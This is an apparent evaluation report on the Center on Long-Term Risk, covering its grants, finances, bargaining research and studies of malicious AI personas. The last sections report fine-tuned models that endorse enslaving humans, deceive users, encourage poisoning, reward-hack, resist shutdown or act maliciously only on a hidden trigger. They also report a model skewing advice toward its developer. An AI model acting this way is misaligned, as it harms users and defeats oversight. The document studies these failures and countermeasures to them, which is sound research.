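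The complaint about a right of reply was fair when the essay appeared, because Knutsson wrote to Open Philanthropy and the foundation only afterwards. But most of the thread concerns his other accusations, such as that Bostrom's CV contained an exaggerated claim. The commenters who defended the guidelines said little about whether the funding depended on them.

### Did the grant depend on the guidelines?

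The order of events fits Knutsson's suspicion, but it also fits an innocent explanation.

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The foundation writes the first version of its guidelines |
| 3 July | Beckstead last updates his guidelines |
| 18 July | Torges sends both documents to Knutsson |
| July | Open Philanthropy awards the $1,000,000 |
| 29 July | Knutsson asks the Foundational Research Institute to remove him from its website |
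| 10 September | The foundation last updates its guidelines |
| 16 October | Knutsson publishes his essay |
| December | The foundation publishes both documents |

Open Philanthropy may have required the communication guidelines before it would make the grant, or the two organisations may have agreed separately on the guidelines and then the grant as they came to trust each other. The order of events fits both explanations.

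Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it wanted the grant to influence how its grantees approached longtermism. The foundation worked on the guidelines with Beckstead, who was also investigating the grant. The foundation wrote in its plans for 2020 that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example.

In messages that Knutsson quotes, Torges acknowledged to him that the coordinated effort meant "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, Torges expected widely read texts to take the foundation's perspective into account. The foundation had already commented on material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to its research retreat in May. This benefit did not depend on the grant.

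The claim that the grant was conditional has weaker support. Knutsson says he gathered from a conversation with a manager at the foundation that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines, but the manager may have been guessing. His suggestion that Beckstead wanted to suppress rival moral views is an inference that no document confirms. Knutsson says he does not have conclusive evidence for everything he raises.

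Knutsson (2019) also published an account of his exchange with Torges in November, in which he asked whether a grant would be more likely or larger if the foundation wrote the guidelines. Torges replied that he could not share further information, and later that the foundation did not want to engage with Knutsson on the issue. Open Philanthropy told Knutsson that it had nothing to add to the grant page. Organisations often keep grant discussions private, and neither had much reason to help a hostile critic, but either could easily have said so if there had been no condition.

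The public version of the foundation's guidelines dates from September, about two months after the grant. Knutsson remembers a July version that may have urged writers more strongly to cite particular texts, and says the foundation refused to send it to him again. Nobody outside the foundation can check how much the text changed after he complained.

The foundation may not have needed an explicit condition to adopt the guidelines. It knew that a much larger funder was uneasy about its communication, and it expected more careful communication to attract money, so it had a financial reason to adopt them even if nobody at Open Philanthropy asked. It also had non-financial reasons, since it had already moved away from public moral advocacy after feedback from other groups and thought research on s-risks was more important.

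The foundation later admitted that it had not sought feedback on the guidelines systematically enough and should have published them sooner. Publishing them addressed the complaint about secrecy, but the disagreement over what each side is expected to do under the guidelines remains.

### A postponed review and no sign of a second grant

The foundation promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and said that it might abandon them in the worst case. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk postponed the evaluation by a few months. In *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, the center said that it had talked to Open Philanthropy's staff and extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It said that it had devoted fewer resources to the review than it wanted and planned a more thorough effort during 2022.

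The center does not appear to have published the results of that review or announced since then that it has renewed or dropped the guidelines, so it is unclear whether they are still in force. In its 2021 report, the center said it might try broader communication, such as podcasts and public talks, after revisiting its strategy.

At that time the center still left much of its research unpublished because it thought drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. It acknowledged that this made an informative public review of its progress difficult. Such caution also makes fundraising harder, because donors who do not already know the staff have less evidence to judge their work by.

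The 2019 grant would have run out around the middle of 2021. The Center on Long-Term Risk's reports for 2020 and 2021 mention no further grant from Open Philanthropy, and the 2021 report credits the center's good financial position mainly to the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Macroscopic Ventures. *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* reported a short-term funding shortfall and set a minimum fundraising goal of $750,000. A large renewal would have made that shortfall less likely, but the reports may not have mentioned a small one.

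The center's transparency page, last updated in November 2025, lists Open Philanthropy as a past institutional donor but gives no amounts or dates. The $1,000,000 grant from 2019 could by itself account for that listing. There appears to be no public record of a later grant to the center or the foundation under the name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving.

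## Center on Long-Term Risk: its donors, its 2023 shortfall and its own small grants

The Center on Long-Term Risk spent about £2.4 million in 2024, roughly a hundred times what it spent in 2014. When it became an independent charity, most of its income came from people or organisations connected to its board. A funding shortfall at the end of 2022 forced it to cut its plans by 30 per cent, but it recovered within a year. Its small grant fund has awarded about $1.6 million since 2018, mostly to students and researchers.

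### Income and spending

The center started in July 2013 and had no expenses that year, because volunteers did all the work. It spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its transparency page. From 2015 to 2021 it operated inside the Effective Altruism Foundation and that charity's predecessors, which from 2018 counted its finances as part of their core budget. Clear figures therefore start only in July 2021, when the center registered as a British charity.

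The totals below come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022, 2023 and 2024). The Charity Commission's official register, *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, has the same figures in rounded form.

| Period | Income | Spending | Cash at the end | Income from related parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3,375,082 | £1,720,947 | £914,356 | 81% |
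| 2023 | £3,043,328 | £2,007,736 | £2,070,934 | 54% |
| 2024 | £2,310,362 | £2,355,759 | £2,520,823 | 20% |

The first row covers 18 months. In British charity accounts, related parties are people or organisations with close ties to the charity, such as its trustees and bodies they control.

A large part of the spending went on offices. The center spent about £567,000 improving a rented office in London, then decided to leave it at the end of 2024, so it had to write off the whole cost within about three years. In 2024, rent, maintenance, the write-offs and a £115,000 provision for repairs owed to the landlord came to about £994,000, compared with £857,000 for staff.

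The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* set spending at £1.5 million, a third less than the year before. This does not imply an equal cut in research, because the total leaves out write-offs and the center's grants to others, and planned staff costs were slightly higher than the previous year's actual staff costs. The center expected to pay £153,000 for its new office.

Comparing the Center on Long-Term Risk's planned and actual staff costs shows when it was short of money and when it had other problems. The plans for earlier years come from its *CLR Budget 2022*, *CLR Budget 2023* and *CLR Budget 2024*. The 2024 budget has a middle case and a more ambitious one, and the table uses the middle case.

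| Year | Planned income | Planned staff costs | Actual staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.00 million | £1.27 million | £0.88 million (from July 2021) |
| 2023 | £1.90 million | £0.81 million | £0.94 million |
| 2024 | £2.36 million | £1.26 million | £0.86 million |
| 2025 | £1.97 million | £0.88 million | |

The planned income leaves out money reserved for the center's grant fund. In 2024 the center spent about a third less on staff than planned, even though it had enough cash for a year, so money probably did not limit hiring. A lack of money clearly limited hiring in 2023, when the center budgeted over a third less for staff than in 2022. It also cut its travel budget from £68,200 to £12,500 and removed £51,279 budgeted for outside researchers.

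### The donors

The center's transparency page lists Community Foundation Ireland as an institutional donor, along with Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Community foundations usually pass on money from private donors, so the money may have originally come from someone else.

Individuals also give to the Center on Long-Term Risk. In December 2021 it still listed supporters who had pledged a share of their income first among its funding sources. But the new charity received £18,774 in direct donations in its first 18 months, compared with £3.3 million in grants. Direct donations reached £172,252 in 2024, or 7 per cent of income. These figures somewhat understate individual giving, because the Effective Altruism Foundation also collected donations for the center and passed them on.

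The accounts do not name the related parties that provided most of the early money. The most likely candidate is Macroscopic Ventures, then called Polaris. Ruairi Donnelly chaired the center's board until July 2023, and Jonas Vollmer has served on the boards of both organisations. The trustees describe Polaris as an affiliated organisation that funded the center and that the center had advised on grants. The Effective Altruism Foundation may be another of the related parties.

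The fall from 81 to 20 per cent may reflect a change in classification rather than new independent donors. Income from everyone else rose from £0.6 million to £1.8 million, but Polaris may no longer have counted as a related party after Donnelly left the board, so the same donor could have moved from one category to the other without giving any less. The 2024 income also includes money that the Effective Altruism Foundation handed over as it began to close down, which the center cannot expect to receive again.

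### Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the center in 2025, from Jaan Tallinn, and $362,000 in 2026, with $207,000 from Tallinn and $155,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also funds Open Philanthropy, which made the 2019 grant, so his money was set to reach the center again.

Secondary listings show two much larger grants from the fund to the center, $1,218,000 in 2021 and $1,327,000 dated January 2023. These figures are less certain than those for 2025 and 2026, but the center's accounts are consistent with the second grant, which was worth roughly £1.05 million. In 2023 the center received about £1.4 million from donors who were not related parties. If the listing is right, the grant provided about a third of the center's income that year.

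Few other recipients on the fund's recent lists work on related problems. In 2026 the fund recommended $457,000 for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which wants AI models to be compassionate. That was more than the center received. The fund also recommended $108,000 for Modeling Cooperation, which shares its name with a project the center supported in 2019.

Tobias Baumann, a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk, co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies how best to reduce suffering. The group does not appear among the recommendations for 2025 or 2026, or among the named recipients of the Center on Long-Term Risk's own grants.

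### The shortfall at the end of 2022

In its fundraising appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that it had a short-term funding shortfall "due to recent events". It had cut its original 2023 budget by 30 per cent, and staff had accepted voluntary pay cuts. With these savings, it had enough money to operate for six months.

| Goal | Sum sought | Runway | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | Gain time to seek a large institutional grant in the first half of 2023 |
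| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months | Reverse some of the cuts |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months | Also add a few staff |

Each step adds three months, but the sums rise unevenly because the larger goals also fund a larger organisation. Under the minimal goal, $750,000 would cover three more months, or $250,000 a month. At that rate, the six months already covered would cost about $1.5 million. Adding the main goal gives $3.67 million for twelve months, or about $306,000 a month. On these rough figures, the main goal would have let the center spend about a fifth more each month than the minimal one.

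The appeal did not identify the recent events or name a donor. The most likely explanation is the collapse of FTX in November 2022, which froze part of Polaris's money. Connected donors had provided four-fifths of the center's income. One commenter on the appeal wrote as if the center had lost a big donor. But the collapse also affected other effective altruism donors, so Polaris may not have been the only cause.

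The center had also spent £608,000 on office improvements and other equipment in its first 18 months. It had £914,000 in the bank at the end of 2022, and would have had about £1.5 million without those purchases. The center may have planned the new office when it expected its income to keep growing, but a cautious charity that depended so heavily on a few connected donors might have waited.

A reader asked whether a donation of $1,000 would be wasted if the center missed its goals. A staff member replied that the center might then have to shrink sooner, but that a donation would still help and insolvency was very unlikely.

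The center's income in 2023, including money for its grant fund, was £3.04 million, almost 50% more than the £2.06 million it had budgeted. Related parties gave £1.63 million of this, so donors connected to the center were still giving. At the end of the year, the center had enough cash to cover about a year's spending. The accounts do not show how much of the money came from the appeal, so it is unclear which of the three goals the appeal reached.

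### New leaders and a smaller appeal

In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 for 2026, little more than half the minimal goal of its 2022 appeal. The center had needed the earlier money to keep going, but now it wanted to hire one to three researchers who run experiments on AI models, one conceptual researcher and a coordinator for its community work. The money would also pay for computing and help it keep a year's reserves.

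Jesse Clifton, who had become the center's executive director in August 2023, stepped down in January 2025 and took an advisory role that includes research. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director. Taylor left in August 2025, after about six months. Cook stayed, and Niels Warncke took charge of the experimental research.

The trustees said they had hired internally because the new leaders were familiar with the center's work, but the center said that staff departures had significantly affected its community building. It hired four summer fellows in 2025, down from ten the year before, despite a record number of applications. It said it kept the group small to maintain the quality of the mentoring.

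The center does not appear to have announced whether it raised the $400,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendation would have covered about 90% of that amount, but it is unclear whether the center counted the recommended money towards its goal.

### The CLR Fund

The center runs a separate fund for people and projects outside its staff. Donors can give to it directly, and the center must use that money for grants. The center's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026. The table converts pounds at $1.26, the rate implied by the dollar version of *CLR Budget 2024*, and the one grant in euros at $1.11.

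| Type | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 25 | $778,000 | $31,000 |
| Study | 12 | $692,000 | $58,000 |
| Teaching buy-out | 4 | $134,000 | $34,000 |
| Career support | 5 | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| All | 46 | $1,634,000 | $36,000 |

One grant accounts for a third of the research total, so the average is misleading. Half of the research grants were worth about $11,400 or less, enough for a few months of one person's work. In 2019 the fund gave £66,000 for one teaching buy-out, so that the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed could spend a year working on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, instead of teaching.

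Many of the grants are bets on people more than on projects. In 2019 a team asked for $75,000 to model how competitors could avoid a dangerous race to build AI. One reviewer was tentatively negative, and another doubted that the method could be usefully applied to AI races yet. The fund's managers gave $20,000 anyway, mainly as an investment in the team's careers, and encouraged them to consider other research. The fund also gave a student $7,000 to hire a college consultant, because he was committed to the center's mission and a place at a top university might help his career.

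Some of these grants brought the center new staff. Anthony DiGiovanni received $83,343 for his graduate studies, which at first freed him from about 15 hours of teaching a week. He later joined the center's research team. Daniel Kokotajlo received a teaching buy-out in 2018, became a lead researcher at the center and left for OpenAI in 2022. Warncke, who now leads the experimental research, received £3,200 in 2024 for a project with the center's staff before he joined as a fellow.

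The fund has also awarded about $260,000, or 16 per cent of all its grant money, to three people who had already worked for the center: Johannes Treutlein, Tobias Pulver and Kaj Sotala. For the grants to Treutlein and Pulver, two of the three fund managers had worked with the applicant. The managers said they had considered the conflict of interest carefully and that grants within their own network were particularly cost-effective to make.

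That is partly true, since a manager who has worked with someone for years does not have to guess how good they are. But managers may overrate people they know, and a talented applicant they don't know has no former colleague on the committee. The current managers, Baumann, Emery Cooper and Stefan Torges, decide by simple majority. Baumann and Torges are trustees of the center, and Torges and Cooper used to work there.

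### Bargaining agents at the University of Michigan

The fund's largest grant was $251,060 to the University of Michigan in October 2021, for a two-year project led by the computer scientist Michael Wellman. It paid for part of his and a senior researcher's time, a graduate student, travel and computing.

Wellman's group uses empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for situations too complicated to analyse with equations. Suppose two AI systems have to divide 100 computers, and each can follow one of three strategies: insist on 60, offer an equal split, or start high and gradually give way. Researchers simulate all nine pairings many times, record the average results in a table, and look for a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by switching alone. They can then add new strategies, such as ones an AI system has learned by trial and error, and repeat the analysis. The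 project aimed to extend this method and use it to design and test bargaining agents.

The managers hoped that publications would lead researchers who train several AI systems together to pay more attention to bargaining, and that other researchers would use the project's software to work on solutions. Both benefits depend on people outside the project, which may be why the managers disagreed about the value of the research, though they did not publish their arguments. They concluded that it was "a bet worth taking", partly because Wellman was an accomplished academic who shared their concern about advanced AI.

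It is hard to judge whether this grant succeeded because the center has not updated its entry, though it has updated those for some other grants. The grant used almost half of the money the fund awarded in 2021, and the same sum would have paid for about 20 typical research grants.

### Wild animals and spare money

In September 2019 the fund gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of animals in nature, for research on how to help them over the long term. The managers had a generally favourable view of the group but had not evaluated it thoroughly. They found the proposal's long-term considerations underdeveloped and some of its expectations too optimistic. They also did not think the research contributed to the fund's main priorities, although it might increase concern for preventing suffering.

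The fund's managers approved the grant partly because they had a lot of money available. This makes sense if the money would otherwise have sat unused, but a fund can usually save money for better applications. The managers also disclosed that the Wild Animal Initiative came out of a merger involving a project that the Effective Altruism Foundation once housed.

The managers wrote that they might make no more grants in this area, but in August 2020 they gave $47,409 to the charity Animal Ethics, hoping for a lasting change in people's moral outlook. They worried that animal activists might promote harmful ideas, such as destroying rainforests to prevent the suffering of animals living there, but were reassured that Animal Ethics was careful about this. In 2022 the fund made another grant, of £8,000, to free a doctoral student from teaching for research on long-term wild-animal suffering.

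### A fund that almost stopped giving

The fund's awards peaked at about $531,000 in 2021. In 2024 it made ten grants worth about $170,000, including £39,180 for a student's master's degree at the London School of Economics. From January 2025 to March 2026 it made only three, worth about $7,800 in total. They supported research on harmful AI behaviour that emerges from narrow training, the conditions for particular harmful scenarios, and how AI agents might influence each other without direct contact.

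The total value of the Center on Long-Term Risk's grants for 2023 is uncertain. An earlier version of its *CLR Fund* page listed eight grants worth $132,500, the current list has five worth about $99,000, and the trustees counted seven worth about $120,000. For 2024, the list and the accounts again differ on the number of grants, but their totals agree to within about 3 per cent.

At the end of 2024 the center still held £127,507 that it could use only for these grants, enough for about 14 research grants of the typical size, so a lack of money does not explain the near-halt in 2025. The managers may have received fewer good applications, had less time to assess them or become more selective, but the center has not said why. Staff departures may also have contributed, since fellows and former fellows had been among the regular recipients.

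## What the Center on Long-Term Risk studies: bargaining methods and malicious AI personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk has two main research programmes. One looks for ways to make failed bargaining between AI systems less destructive, and the other studies how AI models acquire malicious traits. The bargaining research addresses large-scale suffering more directly, but the research on malicious traits is easier to test and more useful to donors who worry mainly about AI takeover.

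### Clifton's agenda of 2020

The work on bargaining builds on a research agenda that Jesse Clifton wrote before he became the center's executive director. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is about how to prevent failures of cooperation between actors that have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such failures include wars, extortion and long, wasteful arms races. They could happen even without independent AI agents, for example between two governments that rely on powerful but narrow AI tools.

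Clifton thought AI systems might become better than people at binding themselves to promises and threats, at changing their own goals or building successors, and at predicting each other. One danger resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 10. In one equilibrium, the drivers choose independently and each goes straight 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games.

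In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they are certain to crash. AI systems or their owners might rush to make binding threats in the same way. Transparency could help, because a country that watches its neighbour closely may detect a doomsday device before it is finished. It could also encourage such threats, because a driver has less reason to throw out his steering wheel if the other driver cannot see him do it.

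Much of the agenda consists of open questions, including these:

- Which distribution of power among AI systems makes catastrophic conflict least likely?
- Would an AI system that escaped control have goals close to human values or completely alien ones?
- How does training several AI systems together affect the way they treat each other?
- How do people bargain when they supervise AI systems or negotiate with them?
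- Could research on binding commitments make extortion easier?

Clifton also adapted an idea from Powell, who studied why states go to war over things they cannot divide. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Country A would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and each side would suffer losses of 20 from fighting. On average, war is worth 50 to A and 10 to B. If both trust a computer simulation of the war, they can run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. This is worth 70 to A and 30 to B on average, because neither suffers the losses of a war.

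The two countries would still have to agree on the simulation, and the loser would have to hand over the territory. If each country thinks it is stronger than the other believes, they may argue about the simulation instead of the land. Clifton suggested letting a trusted third party estimate the odds, but then the countries would have to agree on that third party.

### A harmless substitute for war

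Caspar Oesterheld proposed a related idea in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the center's *Research* page. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) later gave the idea a general mathematical form. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits at least one party and harms none. Their version is "safe" because the parties do not have to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

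In the main example, two fictional countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, whose judgment it trusts more than its own, to decide whether to send an army to claim the desert. If both representatives do, the countries fight a devastating war and each loses 3 points. If only one does, that country gains 2 points and the other gets nothing. If neither does, each gains 1 point.

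The countries could tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and send only a political leader to make the demand. If both leaders demand the desert, no war follows and each country gains 1. But if the representatives knew a clash was harmless, both would always make the demand. Each country would then gain 1 every time, which is worse for a country whose representative would otherwise have won the desert.

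The countries therefore also agree to reward their representatives as if a clash between leaders were a war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first and Bobbesia's second.

| What the representatives do | Reward to the representatives | Result for the countries with armies | Result for the countries with leaders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland's demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
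| Only Bobbesia's demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same rewards whether they have armies or not, so they should make the same choices. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both will demand it with leaders, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three rows, the countries get what they would have got with armies. Neither country can end up worse off, whether the representatives are timid, aggressive or unpredictable.

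For example, the game has an equilibrium in which each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. They would then clash one time in sixteen, and the substitute would raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The countries do not need to know these odds. If the representatives would never have clashed, the substitute changes nothing.

Let G be the original game, G′ the game the representatives receive instead, and Π(G) the outcome when the representatives play G. The function u gives the original parties' payoffs, not the rewards promised to the representatives. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every party with certainty. It is a strict improvement if at least one party also has some chance of doing better. A change that helps every party on average but sometimes harms one of them does not qualify.

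### What the guarantee depends on

One of the two assumptions Oesterheld and Conitzer make about the representatives is that they never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options does not change how they play. Going unarmed is such an option in the full game, because an armed neighbour would invade. The assumption may fail if the representatives can make further commitments of their own or meet repeatedly.

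They also assume that representatives play two games the same way if the payoffs have the same structure. A person might not: a diplomat who hates bloodshed could be cautious with a real army and reckless with a pretend one, however large the financial penalty. It might be easier to give an AI system the required preferences, but its designers would have to make it treat the harmless clash as seriously as a war.

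The countries must also be able to see and trust each other's instructions. If Aliceland disarmed and Bobbesia did not, Bobbesia would invade and Aliceland would lose 5. Each side's instruction is therefore to use the substitute if the other side has given an equivalent instruction, and otherwise to send the army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can form an equilibrium, as long as each side's default result is at least as good as the worst result the other could force on it.

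Some safe improvements need only one party to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two people each own a robot. The robots choose between two projects and share a resource. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, and the second can guard it, but guarding it lowers both owners' payoffs. The first owner forbids her robot to steal, but tells it to value the projects as it would if stealing were still allowed. The second robot can then stop guarding the resource, and the choice of projects stays the same. Whichever projects the robots choose, each owner's payoff rises by at least 1.

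Several safe improvements may be available, and the countries could still end up in a dispute over which to use. When both demand the desert, they could share it, draw lots or award it to Aliceland. Each country prefers all of these to war, but Bobbesia would rather draw lots than give the desert away.

### Deflecting threats

The center is interested in this research partly because of concerns about extortion. Clifton gives an example in which a target who gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2.

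A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a party adopts so that others will threaten it instead of something that really matters. For example, an AI system could be designed to object to someone publishing a meaningless number as strongly as it objects to the torment of digital minds. If the threatener would lose less by publishing the number than by tormenting digital minds, it should prefer that threat. The system gives in just as often as before, but when it refuses, the threatener publishes the number instead of causing suffering.

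This works only if the system is as likely to give in to the harmless threat as to the real one. If it ignored threats about the meaningless number, the threatener would go back to threatening digital minds. The threatener must also prefer not to carry out threats. A threatener who wanted digital minds to suffer would have no reason to accept a substitute.

### Why AI systems might not use these methods

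In April 2026 the center published a new agenda, DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. DiGiovanni expects that AI systems capable of causing a catastrophic conflict will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but he worries that people or early AI systems could accidentally make this impossible.

Developers who fear losing control of an AI system might, for example, forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed all humans, the surviving systems could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception that lets a system adopt surrogate goals when it cannot consult humans.

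AI systems could also have reasons to refuse a harmless substitute for war. If a system would demand 50 per cent of a resource when a clash meant war, but 60 per cent when a clash was harmless, its opponent would foresee this and might reject the substitute. One remedy is for the system to demand exactly what it would have demanded if its opponent had refused to take part. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) prove in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that each party can then prefer to take part, given certain beliefs about how others behave. No party ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. DiGiovanni now wants to test how far this result depends on those beliefs, and on the assumption that parties commit independently and can verify how others would have acted.

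Promoting the method could also backfire. A system that expects most clashes to be harmless may decide to demand 60 per cent before it knows whom it will face. If its opponent does not use the method, a real war is then more likely than if the system had demanded 50 per cent. To prevent this, some researchers want systems to demand only what they would have demanded if they had known the opponent would not use the method. DiGiovanni has not decided whether this stricter rule is necessary.

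Another risk is that teaching AI models about these methods during training could change their behaviour in other negotiations in unexpected ways. The center therefore plans to look for narrow, unmistakable errors, such as a model recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, and to avoid reshaping how models bargain in general. In 2025 it also began drafting policies to propose to AI companies.

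The work is still at an early stage. DiGiovanni's impression, which is not a measured result, is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. By mid-2026 the center had held a workshop, published a brief report on whether models accept commitments that rule the method out, and started building a test of how well models understand it. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes progress as limited by "very limited capacity". The center planned a four-week online course for August to find more researchers.

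This research is the center's most direct attempt to reduce the suffering that failed threats could cause. But it can help only if several powerful AI systems exist, can make commitments that others trust, and would otherwise carry out threats. The center also contributes less if AI systems would mostly discover the method themselves. For instance, if 90 per cent of them would use it anyway and the center's work raised that to 92 per cent, it would remove a fifth of the remaining danger.

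A donor who wants to prevent AI takeover has less reason to fund this work. DiGiovanni illustrates one version of the method with two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50 per cent share and the other demands 80 per cent, threatening to trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under the improved plan they make the same demands, but if bargaining fails, both try to seize control without the device. This would be much better for someone who fears extinction or mass suffering, but humans might still lose control. A donor focused on takeover may also dislike any exception that lets an AI system change its own goals.

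### Why malice matters more than indifference

Safe Pareto improvements cannot help if a party wants its opponent to suffer as much as it wants to gain. Anything that made one side better off would make the other feel worse off, so no outcome would be better for both. The center runs experiments to study how AI systems might come to have such motives.

This programme began with measurement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024), by Mia Taylor, lists tendencies in AI systems that might make large-scale suffering more likely, such as making large threats, escalating conflicts and recommending harsh punishments. The center has since shifted towards studying where such tendencies come from and how to prevent them. It is now also concerned with AI systems that might create suffering outside any conflict, for example out of sadism.

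Most research on misalignment, in which AI systems have goals their makers did not intend, treats the loss of human control as the main failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* distinguishes between kinds of failure. An indifferent AI system might kill everyone, but a sadistic one might keep people or digital minds alive to hurt them. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives and flourishes might rate these outcomes as almost equally bad, but the center considers the second far worse.

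The agenda uses the word "persona" for a set of traits that tend to occur together. A language model trained on text by and about many kinds of people learns that someone who sabotages a colleague's work is also likely to lie. If later training rewards one trait, the model may take on the others. The center acknowledges that this explanation probably fits training on examples of instruction-following better than training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

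### From insecure code to general malice

The center's best-known experiment supports this view. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) took finished language models and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. Niels Warncke of the center was one of the paper's eight authors.

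The fine-tuned models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived users. The effect appeared in several models and was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. All of the fine-tuned models sometimes gave normal answers. In a later article in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported that up to 50 per cent of answers were misaligned.

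The model did not become malicious when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it mattered. In another experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It also behaved maliciously only then, so a developer who did not know the trigger could miss the problem.

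The center's researchers also found that the training examples do not have to be harmful. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected more than a thousand examples of reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The tasks were small, such as writing a poem or a simple function. A model might fill a poem with a word that the grader will count.

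Taylor and her colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on these examples. The models then exploited scoring in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because real training uses more realistic tasks and different methods.

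Even unusual tastes can have a similar effect. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned models to say they like unpopular music, architecture and atmospheres. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers to questions from the original study 15.9 per cent of the time. Woodruff's comparisons suggest that this happened because the preferences were unpopular. A model may link disagreeing with most people about music to disagreeing with them about morality.

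These results show that malice can appear by accident, which is what the center most needed to establish, but not that it would last. A chatbot that half the time says AI should enslave humans is far from having a stable wish to cause suffering, and later training might remove the trait. The results also give little evidence about what a powerful system would do if it could act on such a wish.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

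The center also helped develop a simple countermeasure. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. They remove the instruction when people use the model.

Their simplest test used training examples in which every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. After training, with the instruction removed, the model answered in English but still in capitals. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less need for training to change the model's general habits.

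The same method reduced the general malice that narrow fine-tuning can cause. It also helped protect models against hidden triggers and picking up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthropic found in separate work that the method prevents misalignment caused by reward hacking.

The center later found weaknesses in the method. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) showed across seven experimental setups that a model may learn to link everything in the training examples to the added instruction. Both good and bad traits then fade when the instruction is removed, which can make the method look more selective than it is. Varying the wording of the instruction brought back the good traits, but also some of the bad ones.

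Another weakness is that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted behaviour. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced this by training on some clearly safe examples without the instruction. Five per cent of the examples was enough if the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

This work should appeal to donors who worry about takeover. Models that express dictatorial ambitions or resist shutdown are dangerous whether or not they are sadistic, and a cheap way to prevent this would be useful to any AI company. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) say in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risks and suffering risks.

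The same overlap makes the research less distinctive for a donor who prioritizes suffering. OpenAI and Anthropic have both followed up on emergent misalignment, and they have far more money and computing power than the center. Some of the center's recent work also matters to anyone who relies on AI for advice but has little to do with cruelty and is only distantly related to extreme suffering. For example, Warncke contributed to a 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.8 estimated a lower probability of an AI bubble bursting when the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI. In its summer 2026 update, the center said it had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

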